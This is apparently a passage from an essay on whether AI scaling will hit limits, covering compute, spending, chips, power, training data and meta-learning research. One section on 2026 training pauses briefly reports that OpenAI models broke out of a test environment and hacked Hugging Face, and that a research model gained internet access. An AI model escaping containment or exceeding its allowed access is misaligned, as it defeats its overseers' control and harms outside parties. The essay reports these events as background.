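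Epoch expected the dip to be temporary. Scaling up post-training took little extra compute only because post-training started from such a small share of the total. Once it takes up much of the budget, tripling it requires nearly as much compute as tripling everything. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but said that a shortage of good data or of reinforcement learning tasks could make the prediction wrong. There is no public estimate of GPT-6's training compute, so nobody outside OpenAI can check the prediction.

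GPT-5 was not an exception. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 had, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant 56 times as much. Compute grew faster for some models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but Behemoth didn't clearly outperform smaller rivals. The largest training runs were no longer the ones producing the best models. This supports premise 2, because compute grew slowly among the best models, where it should have mattered most. It is harder to reconcile with premises 1 and 4, because the best models kept improving anyway.

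### Installed compute and spending

A company can double its stock of chips without ever training a larger model, if it uses the new chips for experiments or to serve customers. The size of a single run, the installed base and the money spent therefore need separate figures. Epoch's estimates for them differ widely:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 5-fold | since 2020 |
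| OpenAI's total compute | about 4-fold | 2023–2025 |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 3.5-fold | recent trend |
| World stock of AI compute | about 3-fold | 2025 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| Investment by the largest cloud companies | 1.7-fold | 2025 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | since 2023 |

The rates for single runs fit together. Spending that grows 3.5-fold on chips that improve 1.49-fold buys about 5.2 times as much compute.

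The clearest series for one company comes from OpenAI, the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity year by year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Computing power grew faster, about 17-fold in two years, because newer chips do more work per watt. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. GPT-5 came out during this expansion, so its modest size is hard to attribute to a general shortage of hardware.

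The largest training runs have grown faster than installed compute, so they take an increasing share of it, but that share started very small. At 40% utilisation, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, or forty times the training compute of Grok 4. A company with that capacity could train a model with ten times Grok 4's compute using about a quarter of its yearly total.

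### Capital

Money will probably become the tightest limit on training compute by the end of the decade. Training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. If the cost keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, a single run will cost about $75 billion in 2029 and more than $260 billion in 2030.

So far, revenue has grown fast enough to make such plans conceivable. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

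These companies have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, which they can't do indefinitely. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They can therefore still grow faster than the world's supply. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will hold about 80% of the total within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world builds data centres.

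Annual investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. Once the reserve is gone, that investment would have to more than double every year to keep frontier compute growing fourfold a year, even allowing for better chips. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

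This is the strongest case for premise 2 on compute. It leads to a plateau in growth rather than a halt, because a constant yearly budget still adds chips and the chips keep improving. Epoch sees no reason to expect a "wall" even if the slowdown comes in 2029.

### Chips and memory

Lohn and Musser worried about the supply of chips as well as their price. If the old trend had continued, by the end of 2025 training a single model would have required every graphics chip in every data centre for three years. Actual training runs use far less. The AI chips in operation at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 16 million H100s, could in one year supply roughly 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

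The supply of AI computing power is still growing quickly, but more slowly than before. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to respond to ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Demand has recently grown faster than supply. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, although the technology normally becomes cheaper.

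Chips have improved in bursts, so a short flat stretch in hardware data is poor evidence of a lasting limit. *When will we spend enough to train transformative AI*, a 2023 essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that efficiency gains were slowing. This looked right for about a year, because performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024. It then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

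Memory is a separate constraint. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory to hold a model's parameters and the text it is working on. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) at the same time if they used frontier models, but billions if they used efficient open ones. This wide range suggests that memory limits how widely companies can deploy their largest models more than it limits training.

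### Power and the length of training runs

The largest data centres now need close to a gigawatt of electricity, enough for roughly a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. The largest known one is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. Epoch estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100 equivalents. In posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch staff predict that no site will be much larger before the second half of 2027.

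By a rough calculation, all of Colossus 2 could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, nine times the compute of Grok 4. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, the trend will reach the limit of that site around the end of 2026. At the same growth rate, a training run in January 2028 would need 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by then, and such a run would occupy the whole site for about seven months.

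Longer training runs have helped sustain the growth in compute. Epoch AI finds that training time has increased about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but expects developers to avoid runs of more than about nine months. A developer who waits can start with better chips and methods, so a very long run may be out of date when it finishes. On current trends, the largest runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, compute growth of fivefold a year would slow to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

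### Moving data between processors

The other way around the limits of a single site is to train one model at several sites, but this raises Lohn and Musser's third concern, traffic between processors. The largest models don't fit on one chip. Nvidia and Microsoft split each copy of Megatron-Turing, a 530-billion-parameter model from 2021, across 280 chips and ran several copies at once on different portions of the data.

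After each training step, the copies have to combine their corrections, which contain one number for every parameter. At two bytes per number, each copy's corrections take up about a terabyte. Inside a cluster, 280 chips split this data, so each sends less than four gigabytes. The same exchange takes more than eight seconds over a single link of one terabit per second between two distant sites. If the chips need 30 seconds to compute each step and cannot work during the transfer, they lose about a fifth of their time. Engineers reduce the loss by sending data while the chips compute, using more links, or combining corrections less often.

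Lohn and Musser called this communication traffic arguably the main impediment to larger models. Developers have since found ways to manage it. Lockwood reports in *GPT 4.5* that, according to OpenAI's chief system architect, no single cluster had enough compute for that model, so the company had to spread training over several. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google also trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters. Communication makes each further increase in training compute harder to engineer, but it has not yet visibly capped it.

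### The shift to inference and what it costs

Training also competes with inference for the same chips. In 2024, OpenAI used more of its compute for research than for serving users, but in 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between research and serving its roughly one billion users. The final training run uses only a small share of research compute. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

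A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every use, but pays for inference each time the model is used. If training costs $500 million and the model completes a billion tasks, training costs 50 cents per task. If each task also needs $5 worth of reasoning, that cost stays at $5 however many tasks the model completes. Progress that comes from longer reasoning therefore raises the cost of every use.

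Toby Ord has argued that one of the main sources of recent AI progress will weaken. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) is a reply to him. Ord thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so customers must pay for more inference to see the gain. He also thinks it yields too little for the compute it uses. He cites two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics test, using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a 60-point gain from reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times the compute. If reinforcement learning soon becomes too expensive to scale, only longer reasoning remains, and it can grow tenfold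 only a few times before the answers cost more than they are worth.

Epoch agreed that harder tasks often need longer outputs and that spending on extra inference is often better value. It disagreed about how long the cost stays high, estimating very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls fivefold to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost was about a third as much. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

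Epoch also thought Ord's figure of 10,000 was too uncertain to rely on. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, and the slopes depend on a few data points. In one experiment at a much smaller scale, a better training algorithm more than doubled the slope.

Other price data point the same way, with caveats. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) assembled what they describe as the largest collection of prices for running benchmarks, and found that the price of a given score had fallen remarkably fast in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. They also warned that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models, which is close to Ord's complaint. Roodman's estimate of a thirteenfold yearly decline is above Epoch's range. All these figures are based on benchmarks, where small models trained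 to imitate larger ones tend to do better than in ordinary use.

The two sides partly measure different things. Epoch tracks the price of an existing ability, while Ord is concerned with the price of the newest one. If each year's new abilities take ten times as much inference as the last year's and costs fall tenfold, the newest abilities cost about the same every year. If costs fall only fivefold, the price of the newest abilities doubles each year. Ord's slowdown thus depends on whether the inference required grows faster than costs fall, and the data do not yet settle this.

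Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that inference bills have grown partly because models now complete larger tasks. A model writes more when it does a week's work than when it answers a question, just as a person would charge more for the week's work, so an expensive task may still be good value. Rising costs would support Ord's argument only if they rose for the same work or relative to the cost of human labour.

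In the shorter term, AI's popularity may hold back training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* concludes that if present trends continue, demand is likely to exceed the supply of chips soon, especially demand for agents that work through long documents or tasks. Companies would then have to choose between serving paying customers and training the next model. Training runs would grow more slowly even while installed compute kept rising.

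### The pauses of 2026

Security incidents stopped or delayed several of the largest planned training runs in 2026. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, and in mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

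Anthropic then announced its own delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

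None of this is evidence of saturation. A developer faces saturation when it cannot obtain more compute or no longer gains enough from using it. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion on the stock market, and Amodei described a six-week delay as a substantial sacrifice in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which it would be only if the run were worthwhile. Outsiders cannot verify a company's motives, and a company could in theory use a safety pause to conceal a disappointing experiment. But OpenAI returned to training as soon as it had tightened its controls, which would be odd if larger runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains.

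The direct effect on the trend is also small. At fivefold growth a year, a six-week delay leaves the largest run on a given date about 17% smaller than it would have been, and the growth rate recovers once training resumes. Any dip in training compute around the end of 2026 could therefore reflect these pauses, and would not by itself show that scaling has reached its limit. Repeated or compulsory delays would matter more. Amodei has called for rules that block the training of models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security improve to match. Such rules could slow the growth of compute for years, even if chips and money were plentiful.

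## Whether human-made data is running out

Extra compute improves models most when training data grows with it, and most pre-training data so far has been human-written text. If that text runs out, one input to AI progress will have literally saturated. Researchers have put more effort into predicting when this would happen than into any other part of premise 2.

### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the estimate that most later discussion relies on. Their 2024 update starts from the indexed web, the pages that a search engine can find. Nobody publishes a reliable count, so they inferred one from Google's search results. They chose 100 words whose frequency in web text they knew and checked how many results Google reported for each. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results,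 the index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Simulating the uncertainty in each factor gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

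Epoch AI estimated that developers can use between 10% and 40% of this text for training, or roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens, based on experiments in which filtering improved the resulting models. It then multiplied that amount by three to five, because a model can learn more by training on the same text several times. The resulting "effective stock" is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Because this figure includes repetition, the amount of distinct text is much smaller.

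The stock of human-made data grows slowly. Villalobos and colleagues assumed growth of between 0% and 10% a year, partly because Google's index had not clearly grown in a decade. Old web pages may disappear about as fast as new ones appear.

### When training would use it up

Training datasets grow much faster than the supply of human-made data. Villalobos and colleagues estimated from about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 that datasets grew 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI gives a rate of 3.7-fold on its page about dataset trends, but the models listed there fit the lower rate better. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and a year later Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion, 2.4 times as many. Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for a smaller model released the same day, so the larger number may have been inferred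 from compute or may count repeated text. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their largest models, so the trend since 2025 is uncertain.

The largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. At 2.4-fold growth a year, they would reach 300 trillion in 2028, which is also the median date that Villalobos and colleagues give. Their full range is 2026 to 2032. The same simple calculation gives a similar range for when training uses up the stock, from 2026 if the stock is only 100 trillion tokens and datasets grow threefold a year, to 2031 if the stock is 1,000 trillion and datasets grow 1.9-fold. The published model is more elaborate and gives half its weight to a second projection, based on how much compute developers could afford.

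This forecast replaced one in *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), which projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. According to Fortune (2024), the date moved partly because researchers had learned to use existing data better, including by training on the same sources more than once. Experiments had also shown that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and other selected sources, so more text counted as high-quality. No newer estimate appears to have replaced the 2024 one, and the AI Index of 2026 still cites its range of 2026 to 2032.

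Ilya Sutskever's claim that the field had already reached "peak data" in 2024 seems to contradict these dates, but the two are easier to reconcile if he meant easily available text. Most open datasets come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages with about 130 trillion tokens. If 10% to 40% of those tokens are usable, the archive yields 13 to 52 trillion, a range that includes the 36 trillion used to train Qwen3. Training on more than the usable portion means collecting pages that Common Crawl lacks or reusing the same ones.

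Running out of text would not necessarily stall progress. Villalobos and colleagues themselves thought that developers would probably overcome the shortage with other data and more efficient methods. Dario Amodei, whom they cite, estimated in 2023 a 10% chance that scaling would stagnate for lack of data.

### What a training run needs

The rule C = 6 × N × D gives the amount of text that a training run needs. With 20 tokens per parameter, N equals D/20, so

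D = √(20 × C / 6)

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, would need 41 trillion tokens for a model with 2 trillion parameters, or 14% of the effective stock. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 410 trillion tokens, or 136% of the stock. Within the 90% interval, the larger run could need from 41% of the stock to four times the stock.

Because D grows with the square root of C, a hundredfold increase in compute requires only ten times as much text. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, a run with 20 tokens per parameter will need 300 trillion tokens around the beginning of 2028. If compute only doubles each year, such a run will not need that much until 2031. Two parts of premise 2 therefore partly offset each other, because a shortage of money or chips would slow the growth of compute and make the text last longer.

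In practice, developers use many more than 20 tokens per parameter. The compute and token counts in the table are Epoch AI's:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens used | Tokens at 20 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 16 trillion | 11 trillion |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 30 trillion | 13 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 15 trillion | 3.4 trillion |
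| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 36 trillion | 4 trillion |

All except Llama 3.1 405B are sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token, and only those count as N in the compute formula. Each token therefore takes less compute, so the same compute budget covers more tokens. Qwen3-235B was trained on about 1,600 tokens per active parameter. Training small models on extra text to save on running costs also raises this ratio.

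These habits change the result considerably. The last column assumes that the model reads all of its text four times:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter in use | Tokens processed | Distinct tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 20 | 41 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 100 | 91 trillion | 23 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 | 365 trillion | 91 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 20 | 410 trillion | 100 trillion |
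| 5 × 10²⁸ | 100 | 910 trillion | 230 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 1,600 | 3,650 trillion | 910 trillion |

The indexed web has roughly 50 to 200 trillion usable distinct tokens. A training run the size of Grok 4's could already use nearly all of them if it used as many tokens per parameter as Qwen3. At 20 tokens per parameter, the supply might be just enough for a run a hundred times larger.

However, a developer who runs short of text can return to training a larger model with fewer tokens per parameter. Such a model costs more to run, but it still improves with compute for a while. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using five times the usual number of tokens per parameter would bring the shortage forward by only about a year.

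### Reading the same text again

The effective stock depends on how much a model gains from repeated text. In the first large study of this, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes over the same text. Training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as training on new text. One model trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained on one pass over 178 billion different tokens.

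They described the decline with the formula

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R the number of repetitions after the first pass and D′ the amount of new text that would be equally useful. R* is a fitted constant of about 15, so each repetition loses roughly a fifteenth of its value. Four passes are then worth 3.7 passes' worth of new text, and sixteen are worth 10.5. No number of passes can be worth more than 16.

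This formula wrongly implies that more repetition never does harm. In some of the paper's own runs, loss fell and then rose again because of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text at the expense of patterns that apply elsewhere.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured more directly how text loses value when repeated. For each of five model sizes, they trained models on different amounts of new text and used the results to estimate how much new text would match a given amount of repetition. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. By four or five passes, the average repeated token was worth half as much as a new one in models trained on 20 or fewer tokens per parameter. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. Small models trained for a long time therefore need more text but can also reuse it more often.

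On these numbers, five passes are equivalent to about three passes of new text at the lower ratio, while the 2023 formula gives 4.5. The newer result is at the bottom of the range of three to five that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. It comes from models with at most 361 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models, so its accuracy for those is unknown.

Chai and Xiong also found that a fixed supply of text limits the useful size of a model. With 500 million distinct tokens, their fitted curves predict the lowest loss for a model of 164 million parameters trained for about five passes through the data. Beyond that point, using more compute for a larger model or more passes makes the result worse. They used one training recipe throughout, so this limit may not hold if training methods change.

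### Using compute in place of text

Changing how a model is trained can raise the limit on how well it performs with a fixed amount of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model could do with little text and no limit on compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text and trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times as many as the usual ratio of parameters to tokens would suggest.

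With standard settings, too many passes over the text or too many parameters again made the models worse. Larger models kept improving once weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising by pulling parameters towards zero, was raised to about 30 times its usual strength. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several models trained on the same text from different random starting points, brought a further gain.

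| Method | Lowest loss, extrapolated | Gain in data efficiency, extrapolated | Gain with models actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.75 (measured) | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29-fold | 2.09-fold |
| Weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17-fold | 3.75-fold |

A 5.17-fold gain means that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss. Experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens showed similar gains, and the fitted curves suggest that these gains would persist at larger scales. However, leading developers use more than ten thousand times as much text as the largest of these experiments.

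Kim and colleagues also tested the approach by further training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because they improved the training settings for the smaller dataset but kept the original settings for the full one.

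If text requirements grow 2.2-fold a year, as they do when compute grows fivefold a year, a fivefold gain in data efficiency postpones a shortage by about two years. But the method uses an enormous amount of compute. The best ensemble had five models of 1.4 billion parameters, and if each made 16 passes over the text, as the recipe suggests, training took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training one model on a single pass over the same text, with 20 tokens per parameter, takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or one eleven-thousandth as much. At the same ratio, using the method on 100 trillion tokens would take nearly 70,000 times the training compute of Grok 4. Leading developers could therefore run only weaker versions of the method, with smaller gains.

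Other changes to training may help too. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) finds that when the supply of text is fixed, diffusion models make better use of repetition than ordinary language models. Ordinary models predict text from left to right, while diffusion models learn to restore hidden or corrupted parts of a text. Better selection of text may also help. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, and credits the removal of duplicates and poor material. Villalobos and colleagues had expected only modest gains from selection, and a few benchmarks are not enough to show that they were wrong.

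### Data outside the estimate

The indexed web leaves out most of what people write. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold around 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold about the same number. Training on all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. In practice it would help less, because the text is probably of lower quality and belongs to competing companies. Using private messages would also seriously violate privacy and face legal challenges.

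Doubling the stock of text would delay the shortage by only about ten months, because demand grows 2.2-fold a year. The estimate includes public text whether or not developers have permission to use it. If website owners and courts put half of it out of reach, the shortage would arrive about ten months sooner. Restrictions could matter more if they covered the best sources, such as books and news archives, because the calculation treats all usable tokens as equal.

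Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying experts for small amounts of specialised material makes more sense than enlarging the whole supply this way.

Images and video add less than their file sizes suggest. Villalobos and colleagues count an image as about 30 text tokens, a rough midpoint between estimates of three and several hundred. They therefore put the world's images at 300 trillion tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion, before filtering. These amounts are comparable to the indexed web, so using them too would postpone a shortage by a few years at most. It is also unclear how much a model learns about language or mathematics from video.

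Sensors could produce far more data. Manufacturers made about 7 billion camera sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded continuously for a year, they would capture a thousand times as much video as the web holds. Astronomy and genomics already generate data equivalent to about 10¹⁸ tokens, though it is noisy and highly repetitive. Raw data is therefore not scarce, but data with as much useful knowledge per token as good writing may be.

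People's conversations with AI systems are another growing source of training data, and they show where models fail at tasks that users care about. However, companies need permission to train on these conversations, and in many of them most of the text is the model's own output. *From AGI to ASI* raises the possibility that data from models' own activity, in simulations and the real world, could overcome the shortage fairly smoothly. Such data could make the stock of human writing less important.

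### Why people need so much less

One reply to the whole argument is that people learn language from far less text than models do, so the need for trillions of tokens must come from current methods, not from learning itself. Someone who heard 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day until the age of 20 would hear about a billion words, or 1.3 billion tokens, which is much more than real people hear. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens are more than 25,000 times that number.

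One objection is that people also learn by seeing, touching and acting. Villalobos and colleagues roughly equate an image with 30 tokens. At that rate, one image for each waking second over 20 years adds about 13 billion tokens, which still leaves Qwen3 with about 2,600 times as much data. But 30 tokens may be far too low for a second of sight. The gap would close if people took in about 340 kilobytes of useful information per second. Whether the objection holds therefore depends largely on how much visual information contributes to learning, which nobody has measured well.

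People also start with a brain that evolution has shaped. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so it can't contain anything like a library of text, but it may contain a very effective learning procedure. If so, engineers would have to discover a comparable procedure, and they can't learn how to do that from the brain's example alone.

Models and people also learn different things. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on medicine, law and programming, which no one person can do. A better learner might need to read a fact only once, but it would still have to find that fact somewhere. People learn to speak and reason from little text, so a system might too, but their example is weaker evidence that it could acquire all of a model's knowledge that way.

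The experiments by Kim and colleagues used roughly as many tokens as a person might hear while growing up. Even their extrapolated loss of 3.17 was far above the loss of about 1.9 that their curves predict for unlimited text. People don't learn by minimising this loss, so it can't be used to compare them with models, but the gap shows that the best of these methods achieved only part of the improvement that more text would have brought.

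The comparison with people is a strong objection to any claim that AI will always need trillions of tokens, but it doesn't help much in predicting the next few years. If the stock of text stops growing while compute grows fivefold a year, data efficiency would have to improve about 2.2-fold a year to compensate. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2.5-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, but that figure measures savings in compute, and nobody has established how much of the gain also reduces the need for data.

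## Whether learning to learn escapes the limits

People may need so little text because evolution gave them a very good learning procedure. Meta-learning researchers try to produce such a procedure by training. If this worked well enough, an AI system could learn each new skill from a handful of examples, and so learn much more from a fixed amount of data. According to premise 3, this would not help for long, because the search for a better learning procedure also uses data and compute.

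In *The future of deep learning*, a 2017 essay on the blog of the Keras software library, François Chollet predicted that AI systems would collect reusable program parts from thousands of earlier tasks and use them to assemble a model for a new task from very little data. He compared this to the way people learn a complex new video game quickly because they have played many others. One objection is that a system would first have to learn the earlier tasks, just as people first have to play the other games.

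### Two nested loops

Meta-learning consists of an inner loop and an outer loop. The inner loop learns one task, such as identifying five kinds of bird after training on a few photographs of each. The outer loop runs the inner loop on many tasks, measures how well it does on each, and adjusts the learner to improve its results on later tasks. The outer loop uses whole tasks the way ordinary training uses single examples.

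A well-known early method is MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It searches for starting parameters θ from which a model can learn any of the tasks in one or a few steps:

1. Start with random parameters θ.
2. Draw a batch of tasks.
3. For each task i, use a few examples to calculate the gradient of the loss, ∇L_i(θ), which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Take one step the other way: θ_i′ = θ − α∇L_i(θ).
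4. Measure the loss of the adapted parameters θ_i′ on fresh examples from the same task.
5. Change the starting parameters θ so that the sum of these losses falls.
6. Go back to step 2.

The number α sets the size of the inner step. The objective is therefore

min over θ of Σ L_i(θ − α∇L_i(θ))

which is the loss after learning, summed over tasks. The loss before learning does not appear in it at all.

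A model with a single parameter shows the difference between ordinary training and MAML. Suppose there are two tasks, with losses θ² and 0.25 × (θ − 10)², which are minimized at 0 and 10. Ordinary training on both together gives θ = 2, while MAML with step size α = 0.4 gives θ = 8. Before any adaptation, the total loss is 65 at θ = 8 and 20 at θ = 2. After one step on each task, it is 3.2 when starting from 8 and 10.4 when starting from 2. The first task's loss is so steep that one step corrects most of the error, so it is better to start close to the second task's optimum.

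Step 5 takes a lot of compute because it requires the gradient of a calculation that already contains a gradient. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) describes a variant that leaves out this extra work and performs about as well. But this variant still has to run the inner loop again for every outer step. If learning one task takes a thousand steps instead of one, each outer step takes about a thousand times as much compute.

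### Three forms of meta-learning

In explicit meta-learning, of which MAML is an example, researchers choose the tasks and write both loops themselves.

In-context learning happens without any change to a model's parameters. If a user gives a large language model a few words of an invented language with their translations, the model can often translate the next sentence. The inner loop takes place while the model processes the prompt. The outer loop is pre-training, which teaches the model to learn this way because ordinary text is full of small patterns, and the model predicts the text better if it picks them up as it reads.

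Researchers also use meta-learning to discover learning algorithms. Here the outer loop produces a rule for training other models, and each pass through the inner loop is a training run.

| | What the inner loop does | What the outer loop improves | What the outer loop mainly uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit meta-learning | Takes a few training steps on a small dataset | Starting parameters | Many separate tasks |
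| In-context learning | Processes examples in a prompt | All of the model's parameters | Human-made text and pre-training compute |
| Discovery of learning algorithms | Trains a model | The training rule | Many training runs |

Premise 3 fits in-context learning best. The outer loop of in-context learning is pre-training, so a shortage of text or compute for pre-training also limits learning to learn. The other two forms of learning to learn can use tasks that researchers create, and whether they escape the limit depends on how many tasks they need and how much compute each one takes.

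### How many tasks the outer loop needs

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) point out in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* that the number of commonly available tasks is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of examples in each. They therefore made new tasks from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. For each task they scrambled the pixels with a random formula and shuffled the labels, so every scrambled 3 might be labelled 7. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to label an image after seeing a series of labelled examples from the same task.

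With few tasks, the transformer memorised them all and gained nothing from the examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to work out which familiar task it faced, but it could not learn a new one. It needed at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks before it could learn new ones from the examples alone. An ordinary network that received one image at a time never made this transition, and the number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size.

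The learned procedure also worked on other kinds of images, though not always well. After seeing 99 labelled pictures of clothing, the transformer labelled the next one correctly 62% of the time, compared with 51% for a standard training method given the same examples. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, it was correct only 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

All 8,192 tasks came from one dataset, so the outer loop needed many tasks but no new data. This counts against premise 3. But Kirsch and colleagues also found that the transformer's memory, meaning how much information it could hold while it worked through the examples, limited its learning more than its number of parameters did. A method that saves data may therefore need more memory, which is also scarce.

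Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of task variety more precisely in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. In each task, a hidden formula multiplied eight input numbers by fixed weights and added up the products, with some random noise. A transformer received up to 16 examples and had to predict the next output. Because the mathematics is simple, the researchers could compare the transformer with two ideal methods, one that assumes the hidden weights are among those used in training and one that allows for any weights.

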